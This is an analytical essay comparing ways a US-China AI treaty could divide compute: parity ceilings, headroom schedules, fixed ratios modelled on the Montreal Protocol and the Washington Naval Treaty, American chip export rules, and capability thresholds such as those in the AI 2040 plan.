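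The chip limit and the training limits fit together. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision format, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do a modest amount of training but would take a long time to complete a forbidden run. The limit of 16 also leaves most hobbyists unaffected, because few own half a million dollars' worth of chips.

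The ban on large runs would equalize the size of new models the two countries could train, because the limit is far below what either can do. A developer with 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days. China has well over a hundred times that many H100-equivalents, so extra chips would not let an American laboratory train a larger model than a Chinese laboratory could. Both countries would have to train smaller models than they do now. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. The run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example would be 350 times the limit.

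The MIRI draft would also divide political power equally. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either government could block a run of this size in the other's country. Two governments that distrust each other may find that harder to accept than the FLOP limits.

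Chip stocks would remain unequal. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor, but owners would keep their chips. The leading power could still run nine times as many copies of a permitted model, or carry out nine times as many approved training runs. Similarly, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, one of the precedents MIRI cites, limited every American and Soviet underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons but did not limit the number of warheads each side owned.

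Owners would also keep their existing models, so equal rules could preserve an unequal result. The draft lets developers keep running old models, many of which took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. If an American company had a stronger private model on the day the treaty began, it could keep using it, while a Chinese competitor could not lawfully train a new one of the same size. The post-training limit would stop the American company from improving its model much further, but its lead would last as long as the ban, as it would under a freeze on capability.

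MIRI nevertheless counts it as a drawback that its plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This is accurate for the lead in developing new systems, since the training limits and the draft's ban on research towards superintelligence would stop the United States from extending it. MIRI accepts this because it considers a race to superintelligence far more dangerous. It also places little value on the lead, estimating that a lone American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

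The lead in chips could shrink later if China bought enough of them to move towards equality. Countries in the agreement could sell each other AI chips with a presumption of approval, so the present American export controls on chips for China would largely lose their purpose. But each sale of chipmaking machines would need the council's consensus, and Washington could refuse, so China might not be able to reach equality by making its own chips. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, leaving room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. The draft does not divide that total between countries. If most new chips replaced old ones, the ratio would stay near 9 to 1.

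The difference in chip stocks would matter most if the treaty collapsed. Suppose each side put a tenth of its chips into a single run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed. The leading power, with 15 million H100-equivalents, would finish in about a week, and the lagging power, with a ninth as many, would need two months.

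## A ceiling that leaves the lagging side room to grow

A parity ceiling of 90 units lets the lagging power grow ninefold, while a freeze allows it no growth. Under a headroom formula, which lies between the two, the leading power stands still or grows more slowly, and the gap narrows as the lagging power uses its room to grow.

Negotiators could write such a formula in several ways. A fixed allowance keeps the leader at 90 and lets the lagging power grow from 10 to 30 as fast as it can. A schedule raises the lagging power's cap to the same 30 in yearly steps. Unequal growth limits set no final figure but let each side expand its stock by up to a set percentage each year, such as 10 percent for the leader and 50 percent for the lagging power. The table gives the leader's cap first in each pair.

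| Version | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allowance | 90 and 30 | 90 and 30 | 90 and 30 | 90 and 30 |
| Schedule | 90 and 10 | 90 and 15 | 90 and 22 | 90 and 30 |
| Unequal growth limits | 90 and 10 | 99 and 15 | 109 and 22.5 | 120 and 34 |

The results are similar after three years, but the allowance and the schedule then stop at 3 to 1 while the growth limits keep closing the gap:

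years to equality = ln 9 ÷ ln (1.5 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 7.1

After seven years the caps would be 175 and 171, and they would meet about a month into the eighth year. By the end of that year the lagging power's cap would be higher, at 256 to 193, so the treaty would need a rule for what happens when the caps are equal. The date they meet is sensitive to the growth rates. If the lagging power could add only 30 percent a year, catching up would take a little over 13 years.

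### What each side gets

Beijing's main complaint about a freeze is that it makes second place permanent. Headroom addresses this by leaving China room to grow, and it looks even better compared with what China could expect without a treaty. Rhodium Group projected the ratio of American compute to the compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington enforces its controls firmly, the ratio reaches 12 to 1 in 2027 and is between 5 to 1 and 17 to 1 in 2030, depending on how fast China's chip factories expand. If Washington takes a more transactional approach, the ratio falls to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030. The schedule above reaches 3 to 1 in three years, which matches the best of these outcomes for China.

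The leading power keeps everything it has built, so Washington would not have to compensate companies for scrapped chips. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get China into a deal. A rising cap would give Beijing a reason to sign besides avoiding those restrictions.

The leader would have a smaller advantage in running AI. If the lagging power used its full allowance of 30 units and put half into research, and a laboratory in the leading power matched those 15, the two sides would have 75 and 15 units left for running AI. That ratio is 5 to 1, compared with 17 to 1 in Parrack's version at present holdings.

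The value of headroom to China depends on where its chips come from. If the leader's 90 units stand for 15 million H100-equivalents, the schedule's first step of 5 units is about 830,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.1 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes, for the sake of argument, that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026, a figure it calls very aggressive. At that rate, Huawei alone could fill the first step in about seven months. At the 200,000 chips the Trump administration estimated for 2025, it would need more than five years.

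Beijing intends to expand its compute. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, reports a plan for a national network that would run on 80 percent Chinese chips by 2028, but doubts that Chinese factories can supply enough chips. American exports could make up the shortfall, but Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out that keeping China dependent on American technology conflicts with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Beijing might therefore value a cap less if China could fill it only with Nvidia chips.

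*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further. In one of its scenarios, an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and Washington agrees to slow development only after China threatens nuclear war. The agreement applies mostly to the United States. Inspectors concentrate there because China has so little compute, and China might also receive older models or a share of the economic gains. In effect, the lagging power gets unlimited headroom.

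### The ozone precedent

Governments have already used headroom on a large scale, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The treaty limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had used most of the CFCs, and developing countries also wanted refrigerators.

The original wording, in *Article 5* from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), covered any developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person per year. Such a country could delay its compliance by ten years if it stayed below that level. After that, its limits would start from a baseline of its average use in 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower.

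In 1990 governments set up a fund, paid for by the industrialised countries, to cover the agreed extra costs of compliance. China and India had stayed out of the *1987 Montreal Protocol*, but both had joined by mid-1992. The fund was probably not the only reason, since the treaty also restricts trade with countries outside it. But the developing countries did get the treaty to link their obligations to the help they receive. Under UNEP's current version of Article 5, their capacity to comply "will depend upon" the effective provision of finance and technology. A country that cannot comply because the help fell short can notify the other members, who may not start non-compliance procedures against it until they have met to decide what to do.

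CFC use in developing countries kept rising into the mid-1990s and then fell, and the general phase-out took effect in 2010. The grace period therefore allowed growth, as its designers intended, without preventing the eventual ban.

The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person had little to do with this, at least in China. It allowed China's population of about 1.2 billion some 360,000 tonnes a year, while the country reported an average of about 58,000 tonnes for 1995 to 1997. The baseline rule mattered far more because it required China to take the lower figure, which cut its theoretical allowance by more than 80 percent when the grace period ended. A compute treaty could likewise let unused headroom expire.

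There is a catch, since baseline years that lie in the future invite the same rush as a freeze announced in advance. The 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the treaty, has this weakness too. HFCs are greenhouse gases that replaced older refrigerants, among them a transitional group called HCFCs. The amendment staggers both the baselines and the deadlines, according to UNEP and the text in the UK government's *TS 97.2024 Kigali Amendment Montreal Protocol Substances Deplete Ozone Layer* (2024):

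| | Most developed countries | Most developing countries, including China | Later group, including India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline years for HFCs | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| First limit | 90% of baseline in 2019 | 100% in 2024 | 100% in 2028 |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

The added share itself gives a country room to grow. A country might have used 100 units of HFCs in its baseline years and had an HCFC baseline of 100. If it is a developing country, its first limit is 165 units, so its use can grow by almost two thirds. If it is a developed country, its baseline is 115 units and its first limit is 103.5.

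Limits on refrigerants gave rich countries baseline years that had already passed and developing countries baseline years that were still four to ten years away. That delay was tolerable for refrigerants, but a stock of chips growing 2.5-fold a year would multiply 39 times in four years, so a country with 10 units today would get a baseline of 390. Negotiators of a compute treaty would have to write the lagging power's cap into the text as a number.

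*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* offers a better model for half-built data centers. It let certain countries add the output of CFC plants already under construction to their 1986 baseline, provided that they finished the plants by the end of 1990 and that the addition did not take them above 0.5 kilograms per person. A similar deadline and overall ceiling would stop a state from claiming room for data halls it might never fill.

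The members also tightened the allowances. They set the first HCFC limits for developing countries in the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* of 1995, with a freeze in 2016. In 2007 they brought the freeze forward to 2013.

### Paying a rival to build

The comparison fails because the ozone fund paid developing countries to give up the chemical being limited, while looser export controls would help China get more of the compute that the treaty limits. Substitutes existed for the chemical but not for compute, and rich countries lost nothing when India replaced its refrigerators. An American senator could fairly describe looser controls as arming a competitor, and Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, would presumably oppose loosening them.

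The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. The plan would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the best. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman sees no easy way to make such a deal acceptable to both governments. He argues that the features that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make Washington refuse, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

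His objection has force, but it applies more to *AI 2040* than to a modest headroom formula. That plan gives the lagging side the leader's research methods. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises its limit on growth as one doubling a year, enforced by trading compute permits. If that limit applied equally to both countries' stocks, the ratio would stay at 9 to 1. A schedule that ends at 30 units instead narrows the chip ratio to 3 to 1 and hands over no research. Washington might find that easier to accept, because it could decide in advance how much of its lead to give up.

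Unused allowance also creates a military worry. A state that holds 10 units under a cap of 30 can legally build the halls, secure the electricity, stockpile parts and then install 20 more units within weeks. The run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP that would take two months on a tenth of its present chips would take about three weeks on a tenth of the larger stock, leaving the leader less time to respond. Hiding chips would also be harder to punish. A secret cluster of 5 units would put a frozen state over its limit, but a state with 20 units of headroom would still be under its cap. The treaty would therefore have to make any undeclared cluster a violation, whatever the state's total.

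Another complaint is that a ceiling above both sides restrains nobody, as critics said of Vladivostok. This is less true of compute, because it grows so fast. A leader with a cap of 180 units, twice its holdings, would reach it in about nine months if its compute grew 2.5-fold a year. The lagging power would go from 10 to 30 in about 14 months at the same rate, or in two years and eight months if it grew by half each year. The harder problem is that, with the leader held at 90, the treaty would restrain only one of its two members until the lagging power reached 30, which would take a year or more, and Washington would have to explain this to its voters.

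People who want to slow AI down altogether object to any growth in compute stocks. One contributor to the AI Futures Project's plan, commenting on its announcement, preferred heavy restrictions on compute supply and thought these alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Headroom conflicts with that goal, although 20 extra units for the lagging power are small next to the 135 that the leader would add in a single year without a limit.

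### Releasing the room in steps

A schedule addresses much of the worry about reserves, because the lagging power can never legally add more than the next step, which is 5, 7 or 8 units in the example. Negotiators can also make each step depend on inspection. China would declare its chips, and the cap would rise from 10 to 15 only after inspectors had checked them. The following year's increase would depend on a clean report. Beijing would have a reason to declare its smuggled chips, because it could lose the next increase by hiding them.

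*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes the principle behind such inspections. An agreement sets the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible, and inspectors must verify everything above it. The paper assesses only technical feasibility, not the commercial and sovereignty disputes that would be most likely to stall a stepwise treaty. Friedman also favours starting small, with narrow obligations, limited inspections, reversible concessions and conditional relief from export controls. Supplying chips is only partly reversible, though. Washington could refuse further shipments but could not easily recover chips already delivered, and after the final step it would have no more increases to withhold.

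A headroom schedule also needs a procedure for deciding whether the lagging power has earned each increase. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the AI Futures Project's plan for having no actual decision procedures, and a headroom schedule without them would fail at its first disputed inspection. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals to review limits on training runs every year or even every couple of months, and the same meetings could consider the lagging power's cap. Agreeing on a voting rule is harder than scheduling meetings. If Washington can veto every increase, Beijing has no guaranteed room to grow, but if increases are automatic, failing an inspection has no consequences. A workable compromise would be for each increase to take effect on its scheduled date unless inspectors report a breach defined in the treaty.

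American export policy shows why Beijing would want such a rule in a treaty. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 capped the compute that a middle tier of countries could import and, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, used special authorisations to bring their data centers into line with American standards. Washington withdrew the framework four months later. American policy toward China has shifted in a similar way. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, the Biden administration set a fixed limit on chip performance and kept lowering it, and the second Trump administration then returned to the older idea of keeping China a certain distance behind.

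The ozone treaty protected its poorer members against this kind of reversal by tying their duties to the help they received. A compute treaty could likewise suspend some of China's obligations if Washington blocked chip sales it had promised. Washington would want its inspectors to stay during any suspension, when China would have the most reason to build in secret.

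## A fixed ratio between the two sides

Under a fixed ratio, the two caps stay in the same proportion for as long as the agreement lasts. Negotiators settle the shares once and need no rule for what happens after the lagging power has used up its room to grow.

If the ratio matches existing strength, the agreement can begin without either side losing or gaining much. At 9 to 1, the leading power keeps its 90 units and the lagging power keeps its 10, as in a freeze. Unlike a freeze, a ratio can hold while the totals change. If both governments decided that AI had become more dangerous, they could halve their stocks to 45 and 5. If inspections went well, they could allow 180 and 20. A parity ceiling can also be raised or lowered, but states starting at 9 to 1 would need a very large adjustment to reach parity.

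A ratio would also protect the lagging power from falling further behind. If the American advantage rose to 12 to 1, as in Rhodium Group's scenario of firm enforcement, the lagging power would have 7.5 units of compute to the leader's 90. A guaranteed ratio of 9 to 1 would give it 10.

The main weakness of a ratio is that it says nothing about the absolute gap:

| Totals | Leading power | Lagging power | Ratio | Gap |
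|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 45 | 5 | 9 to 1 | 40 |
| Present | 90 | 10 | 9 to 1 | 80 |
| Doubled | 180 | 20 | 9 to 1 | 160 |
| Doubled again | 360 | 40 | 9 to 1 | 320 |

When both compute stocks double, the lagging power keeps its share but falls another 80 units behind. If the two sides use similar amounts of compute for research, the leader can use nearly all of its extra compute to run more AI systems. Under a fixed ratio, the lagging power therefore has reason to want the totals to fall, while the leader has reason to want them to rise.

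A treaty can avoid some of this by fixing both totals. If it fixes only the proportion, its effect depends heavily on whose compute sets the other's limit. If the lagging power may hold a ninth of whatever the leader holds, the leader can build as much as it likes, and the agreement restrains only its rival. If instead the leader may hold nine times what the lagging power holds, it has to wait for its rival to build, as it would under a proposal to hold American research compute at twice China's. That arrangement also magnifies counting errors, because a mistake of 4 units in the lagging power's stock would change the leader's cap by 36, and the Chinese stock is harder to count than the American one.

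### The Washington Naval Treaty

The best-known fixed ratio comes from the 1920s. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships that they could hardly afford, and the navy took nearly a third of Japan's national budget. On 12 November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing a ten-year halt in the construction of capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers. He offered to scrap 30 American ships, 15 of them still under construction. Each navy's allowance would be proportional to its existing strength, which the Americans calculated as a ratio of 5 for the United States to 5 for Britain and 3 for Japan.

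Five governments signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, and it took effect when they exchanged ratifications in August 1923, the date given in the UK Treaty Series' *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924). The reference publisher EBSCO lists the tonnages:

| | Capital ships, tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
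| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Existing strength could be measured in ways that favoured either side. Hughes counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work already done on them, which favoured the United States. The Japanese experts wanted to count only ships that were ready to fight, which raised Japan's share. The two delegations also argued over the battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had listed for scrapping as unfinished but Japan insisted was complete.

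When Japan kept the *Mutsu*, its rivals gained four battleships to preserve the ratio. The United States finished two that it had planned to scrap, and Britain built two new ones. The final tonnages were 5 percent above Hughes's original 500,000, 500,000 and 300,000, so the ratio held. The effect would be larger at a ratio of 9 to 1. If China won recognition for a disputed data center of 1 unit, the United States could claim 9 more units.

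### Why Japan accepted 3

Japan came to Washington wanting 7 tons for every 10 American tons. Its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need about one and a half times the defender's strength. A ratio of 10 to 7 would give the American fleet 1.43 times Japan's strength, too little to attack with confidence, while 10 to 6 would give it 1.67 times. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the American navy had reached much the same assessment, which is why the American delegation insisted on 6.

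The Americans also knew how far Japan would give way, because codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading the cables between Tokyo and its delegation. On 28 November, Tokyo told its delegates to try for 10 to 6.5 if they could not get 10 to 7. If that also failed, they could accept 10 to 6 in return for a guarantee on Pacific defences. Knowing this, Hughes had little reason to offer more than 10 to 6. Any negotiation over a ratio carries this risk, because each side has a fallback number that the other gains by learning.

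Japan got its guarantee in Article XIX of the treaty, in which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. The ban covered the Philippines and Guam, from which an American fleet would have had to operate against Japan, but exempted Hawaii. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, overruled angry officers and accepted the package. According to 1914-1918-online, he did so because the treaty would benefit Japan's finances and its relations with the United States, and because the fortification ban compensated for the lower ratio.

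Hughes gave up little by making this concession. According to the National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, he correctly expected Congress to refuse money for major bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway. The article also concludes that the exchange left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Some contemporaries recognized this advantage. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) dismisses the argument over 6 or 7 as "a cloud of dust" that concealed Japan's real objective.

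The 3 was acceptable because another clause limited what the larger fleet could do. Compute has no equivalent of distance from a naval base, but a treaty could still restrict how the leader uses its larger stock. Equal limits on training runs, like those in MIRI's draft treaty, would do this.

### Cruisers, London and Japan's exit

The treaty capped the total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but the powers failed to agree on how many cruisers each could have. This was partly because France would not accept a low limit on submarines, and Britain would not limit smaller warships without one. The powers then competed in cruisers, and the 10,000-ton maximum soon became the standard size. The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva in 1927 to set the missing limits. They failed because Britain wanted many small cruisers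 to protect its trade and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones.

They succeeded in London in April 1930. They cut their battleships to 15, 15 and 9, which kept the ratio at exactly 5 to 5 to 3, and set limits for the smaller ships:

| Tons | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
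| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Across these four classes, Japan got almost 70 percent of the American total, close to what it had wanted in 1921. The United States also agreed to delay its last few heavy cruisers, so Japan's actual share in that class would stay above 60 percent for several years.

None of this satisfied the Fleet Faction, the officers who opposed the treaties. They objected to the 60 percent ratio for heavy cruisers and to the civilian government's decision to accept it against the naval staff's advice. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi that November, and he died of his wounds the next year. By 1934 the treaties' opponents controlled naval policy, and in December Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. When the powers met again in London a year later, Japan demanded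 a parity ceiling, a common upper limit for all three fleets. The Americans and British refused, and the Japanese delegation walked out on 15 January 1936.

### What historians dispute

Historians agree that the treaty stopped the battleship race of 1921 and saved all three governments a great deal of money. They disagree about what would have happened without it. Some think the governments were already running out of money for the race, so the treaty mostly recorded what they could afford. Others think the United States, with by far the largest economy, would have built well beyond 5 to 3, and that Kato negotiated a better ratio than Japan could have achieved by building. Kato's reasoning about Japan's finances supports the second view.

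Sources also disagree about the treaty's part in the later war. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that Japan gained by defecting, because years of building to treaty limits had shaped the other navies around rules it no longer recognised. The historian Stephen Pelz, cited by the U.S. Naval Institute, emphasises the end of the limits and dates the start of a new naval race to the failed conference of 1936.

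The dates weaken R Street's argument. R Street describes Japan as withdrawing in 1934 and then building without restriction, but the treaty required two years' notice, so the limits lasted until the end of 1936. Japan laid down its first battleship above the size limit in November 1937. In March 1934, before Japan gave notice, Congress had authorised building up to treaty strength. The United States had stayed below its allowance for smaller ships for much of the treaty period, while Japan built close to its own, so part of the American weakness came from Congress's choices. R Street's argument is stronger for the bases, because the United States could not fortify Guam or the Philippines quickly once the ban ended.

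The 5 to 3 ratio lasted about 14 years, with compensation, and the side with the smaller share left because it wanted equality. A compute ratio of 9 to 1 would be over five times as steep.

### The ratio in American export rules

The United States already applies a ratio to China, without China's agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a Commerce Department regulation that took effect on 15 January, ended the presumption that the department would refuse to license chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X for China. Officials now consider each application separately. The exporter must show that its sales of a product to China will not exceed half its sales of that product to American customers, measured in processing performance from the product's launch to the date of the application. It must also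 certify that the exports will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates how many chips this allows China to buy. Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, and CNAS assumes that 85 percent, or 1.7 million, went to American customers. China could buy half that number, or 850,000. The MI325X adds the equivalent of about 40,000 more, for a total of roughly 890,000. CNAS estimates that Chinese factories would produce only 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026. If the department also approved every older chip the rule covers, the total for China could reach 2.3 million.

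An allowance of half sounds like a ratio of 2 to 1, but it applies to sales of particular products. China's purchases come on top of what it already holds, makes and smuggles, while most new American purchases are of better chips that the rule does not cover. With the leader's 90 units again standing for 15 million H100-equivalents, the possible results are:

| | Leading power | Lagging power | Ratio of stocks |
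|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sales | 90 | 10 | 9 to 1 |
| H200 and MI325X up to the limit | 90 | 15.3 | 5.9 to 1 |
| All eligible chips up to the limit | 90 | 23.8 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Same rule for every American chip | 90 | 55 | 1.6 to 1 |

The last row shows why critics worry about extending the rule to newer products. If the rule covered everything the United States has bought, the ratio would be very close to the naval 5 to 3.

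In the table, the American stock stays constant. CNAS also considers what happens if American compute keeps tripling every year while exports stay fixed. After one year, the leader would have 270 units. The lagging power would have 17.6, made up of its original 10, 5.3 from sales and about 2.3 from its own factories. The ratio would be about 15 to 1. The lead can therefore shrink or grow under the same sales rule, depending on how fast American compute grows.

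Phillips-Robins and Tan would replace it with a target for total compute of about 8 or 9 to 1. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a switch at 10 to 1. Washington would approve sales while the American advantage was above that level and stop them when it fell below. Either plan turns exports into a remainder:

permitted exports = American stock ÷ target ratio − Chinese stock from all other sources

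If the United States grew to 180 units with a target of 9 to 1, China could hold 20. With 10 units already installed and 2.3 from its factories, it could import 7.7. If smugglers had brought in another 4 undetected, the correct limit would be 3.7, less than half as much. Moolenaar's switch is even more sensitive to such errors. Estimates of the current ratio fall on both sides of 10 to 1, so officials could not say with confidence whether sales should be on or off. He proposes that the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio each year, but an error would then distort a year's orders, and the chips would stay in use for years after the correction.

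### What the rule had done by late 2026

American approvals of chip sales to China came close to the limit CNAS calculated, but deliveries did not. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that the department approved more than 879,000. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) dates the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026.

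*U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists 300,000 AMD chips for four buyers. This is far above the limit of 40,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS's figures imply for the MI325X. Probably the licences covered other AMD models, or officials did not apply the limit as CNAS read it. CNAS had warned that the rule was a statement of current policy and that the administration could approve exports above the threshold.

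The records mark these licences "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that H200 exports had been minimal. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At roughly $31,000 each, which is what an H100 cost in 2025, that would be fewer than 80,000 chips, or less than half a unit in the example. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had stopped and gave no reason.

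Beijing had also held back demand. According to CNAS, Chinese customs officials told agents in January that H200s could not enter, and the government told companies to buy them only if necessary. On 2 December, Rhodium Group still treated a rollback of the H200 licences as only a possibility. The half-of-sales limit therefore appears to remain in force, with little or no trade under it.

### Whether compute has a tonnage

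R Street argues against any AI treaty partly on the grounds that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". It points out that counting a model's parameters, its internal numbers, does not measure what the model can do, and that outsiders could not tell a lawful research programme from one that broke a treaty.

The point about parameters is correct, but a compute ratio would count chips, and the American government already has a unit for measuring them. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The January rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and adds up TPP to calculate the limit of half. Another rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule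 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), has used TPP since 19 November to limit how much compute a data center may provide to Chinese companies without a licence. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s.

The negotiators of 1922 also had to define tonnage. They used a "standard" displacement that left out fuel, so that navies with long distances to cover would not have to give up fighting strength to carry it. They also limited the size of guns, because two ships of equal weight could differ greatly in power. Similarly, the January rule limits both a chip's TPP and how fast it can move data to and from memory. Japan and Italy also cheated on tonnage, building several cruisers that weighed well over the 10,000 tons they declared.

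R Street makes a stronger point about what the unit leaves out. The two countries' best models are so close in capability that a TPP total is a poor guide to whose is better, though it is a good guide to how many AI systems each side can run. Tonnage was similarly incomplete, because it did not show how far aircraft would reduce the value of battleships.

Counting chips is a bigger obstacle than choosing a unit. A battleship took about three years to build on an open slipway, and the naval treaty listed by name every capital ship each navy could keep. A compute treaty would have to account for millions of chips, each small enough to carry by hand. In an example where the lagging power's cap is 10 units, Epoch AI's estimated range for chips smuggled into China is about 8 units wide.

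## A limit defined by what AI systems can do

A capability threshold directly limits what a state's models can do, because a chip count is a poor guide to their abilities. For example, two governments might agree that nobody may build a system that can design a new pathogen or carry out AI research without human help.

Most compute is used for harmless work. A cap on chips could stop a company from serving more customers and still leave a laboratory enough to train one very dangerous model. A capability threshold would forbid that model without limiting how many customers the company could serve. The same rule would apply to both states, so neither would have the smaller number that Japan's naval officers resented. The delegations could also write the rule without first agreeing how many smuggled chips China has.

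A limit on what AI systems can do would also not need amending as methods improve, unlike a limit written in FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute, doubles every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take an eighth of that in three years. The FLOP limit would then have to fall eightfold to keep forbidding that model.

The US government has already restricted an AI model because it was alarmed by what the model could do. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project recalls how the Trump administration went from opposing all sorts of AI regulation to ordering export controls on Anthropic's Claude and a stop to its deployment. The administration feared that users could get around the model's safeguards.

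### The deal in *AI 2040*

Kokotajlo and five co-authors built the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* around a threshold of this kind. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. According to the project's launch post, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend the deal but give anything like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

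In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), companies in both countries keep training better models after the deal, under a "moving capabilities ceiling". Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and rate until the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts in basically every profession. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. They solve it, and development towards superintelligence resumes in 2040, but the governments could extend the pause if alignment were still unsolved.

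To enforce the ceiling, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect. Data centers that serve customers keep their users' conversations private. Those that train models publish their logs, so outsiders can see each model's design and training methods. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the rule as, roughly, letting everyone see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. The finished models' weights stay private.

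Publishing the research lets others catch up by skipping the search for methods that work. Suppose an American laboratory uses ten times as much compute on experiments, most of which fail, as on training its final model. A Chinese laboratory that reads the logs could train a similar model with less than a tenth of the total compute. The ceiling then keeps the American laboratory from using its extra chips to pull ahead again.

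The leader may give up less than this suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* observes that most advances in one country soon reach the other, sometimes by theft. Still, Kokotajlo calls publishing American methods a serious concession to China. Anthropic, which considers it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead, would have a strong reason to oppose publication.

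In return, Kokotajlo says, the United States "locks in a bit of a compute advantage". He has no firm view of how large it should be and leaves that to negotiators. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* reports some of the plan's limits, which depend on how much privacy users get. They allow 100,000 H100-equivalents for AI services that keep no record of what users type, 100 million for services with a weaker guarantee, and 100 billion for services with no guarantee. These are worldwide totals and do not set each country's share. The largest is more than 6,000 times the world's stock of AI compute at the start of 2026.

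The division of chips would matter more under such a plan than it does now. Once both sides have expert-level AI, their chips determine how many artificial experts each can run. If one H100-equivalent could run one expert, the leading power would have 15 million and the lagging power about 1.7 million. If those numbers doubled every year, they would reach 480 million and 53 million after five years. Astral Codex Ten warns of a similar divergence in economic growth. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese by 100 percent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years.

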